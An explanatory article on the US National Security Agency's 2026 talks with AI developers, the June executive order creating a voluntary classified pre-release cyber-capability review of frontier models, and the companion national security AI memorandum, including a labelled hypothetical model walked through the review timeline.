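# The US National Security Agency's 2026 talks with AI developers about model testing

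## What did the NSA's deputy director say in August 2026?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In 2026 it held talks with companies that build advanced AI models about testing the models for hacking ability and using them in its own work. On 27 August 2026 the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, that the NSA wanted access to "all the models" and was having many conversations with the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the remarks the same day in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, for the sister news sites Nextgov and Defense One.

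The talks stem from two White House directives issued in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June (the June order) sets up a voluntary framework for developers of certain advanced models, as Austin and Barsky (2026) explain in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*. A presidential memorandum of 5 June (the June memorandum) tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is an early and hostile account of the memorandum from a privacy group. Kosiba's remarks are hard to interpret in large part because they touched on both examining models, which is the order's main subject, and using them, which is the memorandum's.

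### The agency and its deputy director

Both of the NSA's jobs depend on software flaws, the mistakes in a program that let an outsider break in. The agency spies on foreign computers by finding flaws in them and secretly exploiting them. It also has to protect American secrets by finding flaws in US systems and getting them fixed. A model that quickly finds such flaws in code would help with either job, but it would help a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang just as much.

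People who have done this work expect attackers to gain first. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told a panel covered by Axios to expect a near-term window in which "offense is uniquely advantaged". Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, argued that sectors with few resources would suffer most. On 22 June 2026 the NSA posted a joint statement by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies' leaders wrote that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk" and called for swift action.

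Kosiba knows offensive cyber operations well. The NSA (2026) announced him as its 21st deputy director on 9 January 2026, after a 33-year federal career. He had been a technical director in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's unit for breaking into foreign computers, and later spent three years as chief of Computer Network Operations. In between, he represented the agency in Canberra and was deputy director of its Commercial Solutions Center, which gave him some experience with commercial technology. His last NSA post before he left was deputy commander of NSA Georgia, the agency's largest field site.

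The deputy director is the NSA's senior civilian. He oversees how the agency carries out its strategy, sets policy and guides operations. In written answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Joshua Rudd, then seeking confirmation as director, said the NSA's director also heads the Central Security Service, commands US Cyber Command (the military's hacking force) and serves as National Manager for the government's national security systems. Because the director has all these duties, a deputy's statement of what the agency wants carries real weight, although a remark on a conference panel does not amount to a policy.

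### The panel in Bethesda

The event was the annual AFCEA/INSA Intelligence & National Security Summit, where two non-profit associations, AFCEA International and the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), bring officials together with industry and academia. INSA (2026) billed it as unclassified, which limited what speakers could say about secret programs.

Kosiba appeared on the "Strategic Priorities Panel" with senior officials from three other intelligence agencies: James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency; William Adkins of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites; and Walter Trynock of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. Letitia Long, INSA's chairwoman, moderated. The hosts' summary of the session, from INSA (2026), covers commercial technology, AI that helps analysts cope with growing volumes of data,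 and faster purchasing, but does not mention model testing. The other accounts published by a host or a panelist's agency don't mention it either. The NRO (2026) covered only Adkins, and AFCEA's *Intel Community Revolutionizes System Development and Acquisition Strategies* (2026) covers Adkins and Trynock without quoting Kosiba.

INSA's page for the summit has photographs, summaries and a list of press coverage but no transcript, so Kosiba's words have to be taken from the two first-hand press reports. They give the main statement in almost the same words: "access to all the models" in DiMolfetta's report and "access to all models" in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

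DiMolfetta's report and GovCIO Media's differ more in the context they give the quotation than in its wording. DiMolfetta presented the remark as news about the government's voluntary testing program, in which the NSA has a key role. GovCIO Media placed it in a passage about the NSA "surging its acquisition and development of AI systems". In that version, Kosiba first said that the agency had used AI for decades. He then said that what had changed "is what these models can actually do". He made the request for access in the same sentence, which he ended with "we're going to take advantage of that".

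As GovCIO Media reports it, the best-known line of the day was at least partly about using the models, since an official who wanted only to measure their dangers would be unlikely to end by talking of taking advantage of them. Kosiba's other remarks on the panel are consistent with that reading. He called the present moment "absolutely transformational from a technological perspective" and said of the contest with America's adversaries that "we absolutely have to win this". He also said that AI would support the NSA's analysts without replacing them, and that people would still check that the systems' work complied with the law.

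Kosiba had made similar remarks about a week earlier at TechNet Augusta, another AFCEA conference. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’* (2026), he called AI "a massively important enabler" in both attack and defense. He also said that agentic AI, meaning models that carry out a series of steps with little prompting, was already at work "in the engagements we are in today". His great worry was falling behind China. AFCEA's *NSA Motivated by Threat Posed by China* (2026) reports that, on guidance from the White House, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence, the NSA was trying to make it "easier, I won't say easy" for companies to work with it. It was doing this partly through "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts that avoid many of the usual federal purchasing rules. Neither account of the Augusta speech mentions tests of AI models. Kosiba's reported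 remarks on testing came later, in Bethesda, when he discussed the conversations with frontier developers.

### What he left out

Kosiba gave few details in his statement about "all the models". He did not say which companies the NSA was talking to, which had joined the testing program, which models the agency already used, or whether any developer had given it a model not yet available to the public. He also did not say whether the voluntary review was already running or still under discussion.

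The second of these gaps was already partly filled. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported, citing US officials, that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the NSA to continue using an advanced model from Anthropic, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain threat. The same officials said Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract to keep the NSA supplied. So the agency was using at least one frontier developer's products well before Kosiba spoke, and he did not mention a relationship that newspapers had already described.

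The gap about unreleased models is more serious. The reports of the panel do not show whether the NSA had access to any such models on 27 August. Anyone who pays for a model already on sale can examine it, including foreign governments. If the NSA has a model before release, officials can learn what it can do while there is still time to prepare, and the agency temporarily holds a tool that almost nobody else has.

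What officials left unsaid at the summit probably doesn't reveal much. The journalist Sasha Ingber, who attended, found them unusually guarded. Ingber (2026), in *What’s not being said at the intelligence summit*, wrote that the "level of self-censorship was palpable" and that the program kept national security journalists off the stage, where they might have asked follow-up questions. She attributed this to officials' fear of upsetting President Trump. That is her interpretation, but the format alone would explain much of it, since Kosiba's moderator was the chairwoman of a host organisation. Ingber also wrote that speakers found it easier to "lean into transformational AI" than to discuss Russia, China's leader or the war with Iran. In this format, an official could express a broad ambition about AI without having to refuse questions about the details.

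### Access and testing

Under the June order, testing a model means that officials give it hacking tasks, count how many it completes, and compare the result with a threshold. They need the model only for the duration of the test, and afterward they keep only the finding. Access means the ability to run the model for any purpose the terms allow. Every test requires some access, so a negotiation about testing has to deal with access first. But an agency can use a model for years without measuring how dangerous it is, and permission to test a model need not include the right to use it for other work.

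DiMolfetta's report distinguishes three possible meanings of "access" here, and the agency and the developer would be in quite different positions depending on which one applies.

The NSA could use a model through the company's own service, much as an ordinary business customer does. The model stays on computers the company runs, and the agency sends it questions. This is the quickest arrangement to set up. The developer keeps control of the model and can change it or switch it off. The agency's questions, which can be as revealing as the answers, also leave its own machines.

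A second possibility is to run a copy of the model in an environment the government controls. Secret material can then stay on secret networks, and the developer may see little or nothing of what the agency does with the model. This option requires the government to have enough hardware. In an article on the NSA and Anthropic, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the spy agencies were short of advanced chips and that the administration was redirecting $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, could run on older chips, but less efficiently.

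The third possibility is to use a model to test the security of classified networks. The model would look for weaknesses in the government's own systems so that staff could repair them, whereas under the June order officials test the model itself. Someone who hears that the NSA is discussing "testing" with AI developers could think of either kind, and they call for different safeguards. When officials test a model, the concern is what others might do with it. When a model tests a network, the concern is that the model, or the company behind it, might obtain information about the network.

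The NSA's access to a model can be partial, and it can end. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some parts of the agency lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, two months before the panel. Because the White House imposed those limits, the case suggests that talks with developers only partly determine which models the NSA can use.

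On 28 August the trade site ExecutiveGov published a summary of DiMolfetta's report that blurred these distinctions. Search engines display its title as "NSA Discussing AI Model Testing With Developers", but the headline on the article itself refers to a "Push for Access to Commercial AI Models". In the summary, *Tim Kosiba*, Bennet (2026) says that the talks are meant to carry out the directive on voluntary testing, but also that the strategy aims to speed up the NSA's acquisition of AI, and puts the background under a heading about "AI Procurement". A reader who saw only the search result would think the talks were about safety, while one who skimmed the article would think they were about procurement. Bennet also describes Kosiba's "all the models" as models "on the market", which excludes unreleased models. Kosiba had not said whether he meant to include them.

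The word "all" is also hard to take literally. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The NSA needs no permission to use those, and the voluntary review does not cover them. The conversations Kosiba described make most sense for closed models, which developers keep on their own computers and can withhold. When Defense One (2026) returned to his August panel remarks in September, it paraphrased him as referring to "a wide range of models". This was the news site's wording and not a correction by the agency, but it is probably closer to what the NSA could expect to get.

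## What do the White House directives order?

The "White House directive" in reports such as Bennet's is two documents that President Trump signed three days apart in June. The order deals with examining models and is also meant to give defenders a head start, while the memorandum deals with using models. The memorandum does not refer to the order, and neither document settles whether the NSA may use a model in its own operations that a company provided only for examination.

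### Section 3 of the June order

Section 3 of the order matters most to AI developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text printed in the Federal Register, gives three officials 60 days to carry out that section. They are the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (the "Secretary of War" in the administration's usage) acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body.

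Clause (a) requires these officials to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order defines neither term, and IAPS, an AI policy institute, noted that it does not specify which factors will decide the threshold.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A developer can calculate that number before training starts. The federal approach could cover a small model that is very good at hacking and exclude a huge one that isn't, which makes sense if hacking is the concern. But because the federal test is secret, a developer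 has to ask whether its model is covered, and officials will share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Clause (b) orders the agencies to design the voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer should be able to ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered and, if it does, give officials access to it for up to 30 days. The developer should also be able to work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will receive the model early.

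The 30 days run before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which Latham & Watkins stressed comes earlier than release to the general public. Many reports get this timing wrong and describe a review before public release, including Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), Fortune (2026), WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

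Under the order's wording, the government gets access to a model first, then the trusted partners, then everybody else. The order limits the government's access period to 30 days but sets no length for the partners' period, so a company that follows the whole sequence could wait well over a month between showing a model to officials and selling it to the public. The order also sets no minimum for the government's period, so a developer that offered officials a single week would still comply.

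The order also calls for "appropriate" requirements on early government access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and including rules on "use" and nondisclosure. Because the rules cover "use", developers could negotiate what the agency does with a model as well as whom it tells. The order sets none of these limits itself. Latham & Watkins expects many developers to care a great deal about limits on the government's access to a model's internal parameters.

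It is less clear what officials would do with the 30 days. In Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, compared the arrangement with the way security researchers privately report software flaws to vendors. Those reports tell the vendor what to fix, but a model that arrives a month early comes with no list of flaws, and Thickstun asked what the government proposed to do with it. WIRED's account suggests officials would use the time to find and address vulnerabilities before the model came out, though Section 3 does not say so.

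The order does not define trusted partners either, beyond saying that their early access should promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The choice of partners matters commercially because a partner can start repairing its systems or building products before its competitors see the model. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned that giving officials a say in choosing partners would let them pick winners and losers, though they thought this was acceptable given the threat. They were writing about the May draft, but the signed order has the same clause.

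Clause (c) bars reading Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". DiMolfetta wrote that the order prohibits such a scheme, which goes a little further than the text, because the clause doesn't affect officials' powers under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini names two of these powers: export control, for which a covered frontier model would be "a strong candidate", and the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand information from developers. A practical example soon followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 9 July, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

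Companies may also feel pressure without any legal order. Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that if most of the industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme will become a standard of care, so a company that stays out would risk its reputation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, add that such a company might find it harder to win government contracts. Both predictions date from June, before anyone outside government had seen the framework.

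### Who decides that a model is covered?

Clause (a) is ambiguous about what the Director of NSA decides. The order first requires the agencies to build the benchmark and determine the threshold, then adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with several other officials. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, finding that a particular model has crossed it, or both.

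The grammar suggests that the sentence is about the threshold, since that is the only thing the previous sentence tells anyone to "determine". But then the order would give the same job to two sets of people, first to three departments together and then to the NSA's director. Nobody would be in charge of labeling individual models, although clause (b) invites developers to ask whether theirs qualifies. Reading the sentence as being about individual models avoids both problems, but it requires a loose reading of the word "such".

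Most commentators who took a position read the order as having the director designate individual models. DiMolfetta's report, carried by Defense One, says that the director decides which systems meet the threshold. Wilson Sonsini, Crowell & Moring and Insurance Journal read the order the same way. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains most clearly that the agencies set the threshold and the director designates the models. An analysis in Tech Policy Press describes the same division.

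Other sources give the NSA a larger role. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) refers to covered models "as defined by the NSA", which suggests that the agency itself decides which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first, as the lead agency for the benchmark, although the order lists the Treasury first. Levi and colleagues avoid the problem by writing that the director will make "such determinations", and Lennett (2026) uses the same phrase in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Ropes & Gray refers to the director's "final determination" but does not make clear what it decides.

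Wiley's reading is probably right, because it gives every part of the clause a purpose. The difference matters most to the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The Treasury comes first among the departments that must build the benchmark, and Commerce must be consulted about it through NIST, but the NSA's director does not have to consult either department on the determination. Both therefore keep a say in where the threshold lies if the director only labels models, but could be bypassed if the director also sets the threshold.

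Developers have no say in either case. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a company can decline the program but "can't decline the label". He is right about the order's text, but the NSA can hardly test a closed, unreleased model until the developer hands it over, so an unwanted label is most likely to fall on a model already on the market. The label also creates no duty for the developer under the order. Its main burden may come from elsewhere, such as the export controls that Wilson Sonsini mentions.

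### How the order came about

The ambiguous sentence was already in the draft that Trump declined to sign in May. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces that draft in full, so readers can see what changed.

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying in, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

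Most accounts say David Sacks played a large part in this. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his post as the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency but still advised the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an official who said that Sacks called Trump that morning without anyone's knowledge and "derailed" the order. He reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American developers and help China catch up.

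Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump by phone between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor credits him, Zuckerberg and Musk with persuading the White House, and adds that OpenAI supported the order. Gizmodo repeats Politico's more mundane explanation that some chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources. Trump may have needed little persuading; one of Axios' sources said he "just hates regulation".

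According to WIRED, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order within two weeks, working with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models were growing more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Senior officials met on Monday 1 June, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night, and aides finished the wording on the morning of the signing.

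The signed order differs very little from the draft. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. The other notable difference BGR found is that the consultation with NIST now runs through the Commerce secretary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) counts the shorter window as the only substantive change, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts "nearly identical".

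*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured both the 30-day window and the voluntary framework. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing. The cancelled signing could explain the shorter window but not the other two points, because the May draft was already voluntary and contained the licensing clause word for word. If Sacks won those two points, he did so before 21 May and then helped to stop a document that included them.

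Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" that would let developers take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document. Cooksey is right about the text, but the 60-day difference still matters to a company in a fast market. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month span in which developers released six models, so several rivals could have overtaken a company that gave officials the full 90 days.

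### What the June memorandum adds

Trump signed the second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject and sets out four "pillars".

Under the first pillar, adoption, agencies must build close partnerships with industry and make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Kosiba's wish for "access to all the models" is closer to this requirement than to anything in the June order. Under the second pillar, adaptation, agencies are to take commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to their needs. They may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

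Under the third pillar, assurance, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also ensure that no supplier can switch off or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. The fourth pillar, accountability, makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, including respect for Americans' civil liberties.

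Section 4(a) requires defense and intelligence leaders to update their purchasing procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The aim is to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. The section does not name the NSA but covers it as part of the Defense Department. The "other transaction" agreements that Kosiba described in Augusta are one way to buy faster.

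Section 4(c) names the NSA's director, who must act through the agency's AI Security Center, a unit announced in 2023 that works with industry on the security of AI systems. Together with the Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, the center must form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. One of the threats is distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and uses the answers to build an imitation. The partnerships may include shared intelligence about threats, practice attacks on AI systems, help with vetting staff and better security for data centers. For a developer, discussing these partnerships is very different from discussing the voluntary review, because the government is offering to protect the company's model from foreign spies.

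Section 5(f) requires the defense secretary, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security work. These methods are for checking systems that the government itself relies on, including whether high-security systems stay up to standard over time. The June order's classified benchmark instead measures how much a model could help a hacker, and a model that is very useful for hacking could still be too erratic for an intelligence analyst to depend on.

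The memorandum also gives the NSA's director a role in planning secure computing facilities and a test range for AI, setting up exchanges for agencies to share data and models, and writing baseline security practices. The computing plan is directly relevant to the shortage of advanced chips that limits what the agencies can run on their own machines.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials differ on how new the memorandum's approach is. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract, whereas the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in the policy itself but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out the parts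 about responsible use.

### The deadlines

The deadlines in both directives run from the day of signing. The table gives the resulting 2026 dates for the tasks that most concern the NSA.

| Due date | Source of the deadline | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 July | June order, 30 days | Prioritize the defense of national security systems; form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| 1 August | June order, 60 days | Develop the classified benchmark and threshold; design the voluntary framework |
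| 3 September | June memorandum, 90 days | Issue a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems; plan computing facilities and a test range |
| 3 October | June memorandum, 120 days | Update purchasing (4(a)); form security partnerships (4(c)); submit standard test methods (5(f)) |

The public record is clearest for the 1 August deadline, though still incomplete. The deadline fell on a Saturday, and the administration previewed the August framework to companies the following Tuesday without publishing it, so the framework can be considered roughly on time. Outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark was ready, because it is secret. Nearly four weeks later, Kosiba still did not say whether the review was running.

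Kosiba spoke a week before the memorandum's 90-day deadline and more than five weeks before the 120-day one. His "conversations" with developers therefore took place while the agencies were still supposed to be deciding how to buy models and whom to work with.

Agencies could meet most of the memorandum's deadlines without the public noticing. The annex is classified. The test methods go first to two White House officials and are published only "where appropriate". New purchasing procedures may become visible only later, in the contracts that agencies sign. The security partnerships are more visible. On 8 December, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported cooperation of the kind that Section 4(c) calls for. The report came about nine weeks after the deadline, but the work may well have started earlier.

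## How does a model go through the voluntary review?

The administration has published only an outline of the review, in Section 3 of the June order. The details are in the August framework, which officials have shown to companies but not to the public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who attended, or heard about, White House meetings on 4 August. Broadly, a developer contacts the government and officials decide whether its model is covered. If it is, they keep it secure and examine it for up to 30 days. Trusted partners receive it next, and then the developer releases it.

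### The 4 August meetings

On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

White House staff went through the document with industry the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies as attending. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a Daily Signal report, also lists Google. Developers of open-source models were largely left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), although Nvidia is a major publisher of open-weight models.

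It is not clear how final the document was. Forlini called it a "current draft" and reported that attendees had suggested another event. Some of Mitchell's sources complained that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work, while others said it was meant to change as the technology developed. These accounts are compatible with the official's statement, since a document can be complete enough to meet a deadline and still be open to revision.

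Officials also did not say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, states that new models "are moving through the secret review process now". But the group sued because it could not see the process, so its statement is weak evidence that reviews under the framework had begun.

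### How officials decide that a model is covered

The order's text in the Federal Register does not name an office for developers to contact or give officials a deadline for answering.

At the August meetings, officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop*. That article is the fullest account of the framework and relies on several people briefed on the meetings. The request makes sense for testing because a model's abilities can change a great deal late in training, so results from an early version may not apply to the released model. Late testing is less convenient for developers, who wanted to know early whether their models were likely to be covered and would have little time to fix whatever officials find.

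Under the order, whether a model is covered depends on the classified benchmark and its threshold. Axios reports that the framework also gives a working definition of a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' sources said the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026), gives a narrower version. Its sources described closed, proprietary US models with state-of-the-art abilities on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. That is closer to the order, whose benchmark measures only cyber abilities. If the broader wording is accurate, officials might treat a model as covered because of a danger the order does not mention, such as help with biological weapons.

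The standard for "state of the art" also rises as models improve. A model released in December could match the best hacking model of the previous spring, which officials had thought worth reviewing, and still not be state of the art. The people Ramkumar interviewed expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might fall outside it. They also warned that developers and the White House could interpret the phrase differently.

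Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that no one had a great understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box", though the few people allowed to see the secret threshold may know.

### How officials hold and examine the model

The order leaves the details of the safeguards to the framework. According to Axios' sources, the model would be stored in a high-security environment, the framework would limit employees' access to it, and detailed logs would record who used it.

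None of the reports establishes whether the developer would host the model or officials would take a copy. The word "stored" suggests a copy but does not prove it. A copy would put the weights, the parameters a thief would need to run the model, on a government system that foreign spies would have good reason to attack. It is also unknown what would happen to any copy after the 30 days, or whether a developer may read the logs. A developer that could not see the logs would have to trust officials to keep to the agreed uses.

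Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and no single office would run it. This is consistent with the order, which gives the work to several agencies jointly. But nobody has said publicly which agency would run the tests or who would decide if the agencies disagreed about the results.

Officials have discretion over sharing their assessments, so a company could hand over a model for 30 days without finding out how it scored.

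### Trusted partners and release

After the government's period with the model, the developer can give it to trusted partners, whom it chooses together with officials. These might include state and local governments, as well as organizations that run essential services, from small banks and utilities to hospitals in rural areas. Section 2 of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help these groups obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

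It is not known whether such organizations are on any list. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which partners would get early access or whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond.

The one precedent is from June, before the framework existed, when the government restored access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 first for a limited group of "trusted partners". According to Protect Democracy, government agencies designated the group's members, and neither their names nor the selection criteria are public. The order gives developers a part in choosing partners, so the framework should work differently, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

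The last step, release to the public, needs no government approval.

### An invented model on the calendar

Suppose a developer is finishing a closed model called Heron and takes it through the whole review. The dates in the table are invented, and the order limits only the 30-day period.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Limit on the wait that follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September | The developer asks whether Heron is covered | None |
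| 15 September | Officials reply that it is | None |
| 21 September | The developer hands over a nearly final version | 30 days |
| 21 October | Trusted partners receive Heron | None |
| 11 November | The developer releases Heron to the public | |

Heron reaches the public 51 days after the handover and 71 days after the developer's first question. Under the May draft of the order, which allowed 90 days, even the trusted partners might have had to wait until 20 December.

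The first possible delay is the wait for an answer about coverage. That wait is two weeks here but could be much longer, especially if the developer and the government disagree about what "state of the art" means.

There could be another delay if Heron changes during the review. Suppose officials find a fault and the developer hands over a retrained version on 10 October. Neither the order nor the reporting on the framework specifies whether the 30 days start again. If they do, the partners could wait until 9 November. This may be another reason officials asked for models close to release, which are less likely to change.

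Choosing the partners could also take time, because the order has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the developer and the government. The two sides could reduce this delay by choosing the partners while officials are still examining the model, which the order does not prohibit.

### What happens if officials object?

Suppose officials find on 19 October that Heron can break into software used by many hospitals, and they ask the developer to postpone the release. The order gives them no power to require a delay. The developer could add safeguards, limit the first release to a small group of partners, or refuse and release Heron on 11 November as planned.

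Most developers would probably hesitate to refuse. Ramkumar reported that industry executives said bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterward. He also reported that OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework. If companies are that cautious before a review has started, an explicit objection from officials is likely to influence them strongly.

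The government also has powers outside the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive to Anthropic under an export-control authority. Within ninety minutes, public access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was suspended worldwide. Protect Democracy states that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later. If Heron were suspended on its release day for the same length of time, the suspension would last until 29 November.

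The review is less voluntary in practice than it is formally. Officials cannot use it to stop Heron, but the developer knows that another department might be able to, and that the government will already have learned from the review what the model can do.

The order creates no right that a company can enforce in court against the government, so even a developer that cooperates fully gets little certainty. Officials who raised no objection to Heron in October could still act against it in December.

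### Why are open-weight models outside the review?

The framework excludes open-weight models. Axios and Ramkumar reported this on the day of the meetings, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported it the next morning in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

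Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued for open models on the same day at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that he called open source a "vital" part of American AI and said the administration wants US models to become the world's preferred choice. The administration has argued that open models lower costs and support academic research. Open models also let companies and governments use AI without sending sensitive information to an outside provider.

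Competition with China strengthens this argument. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot offer capable open-weight models at low cost, and a month's wait could make American alternatives less attractive. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office argues that the government's "ad hoc and unpredictable" decisions about access to advanced US models give customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. By the senators' reasoning, a slow or erratic review could help Chinese developers even if it covered only closed models.

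The argument against excluding open-weight models is that a developer cannot take them back after release. Anthropic could suspend its two models in June because they ran on computers under its control. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can keep running it whatever the developer or the government decides, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A test before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities. Nextgov pointed to the tension in the administration's position, since it is unclear how officials will assess the security risks of technology that they want the whole world to use.

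Excluding open-weight models is easier to defend while they are well behind the best closed models at hacking, because defenders will already have faced stronger closed models by the time an open one is released. But it means nobody in government needs to see an open model before release, even if the gap suddenly narrows.

Nvidia had an obvious interest in the outcome. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary in the week before the meetings, but none of the reports shows that he asked for the exclusion or that his visit caused it.

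When officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August, they said they might extend it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that exempt models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities. By 13 August the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). There has been no public sign since then that it did.

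Such an extension would be compatible with the clause protecting open models, at least as Axios describes it, because the clause concerns models that developers have already released and the review takes place before release.

### A model the review would not reach

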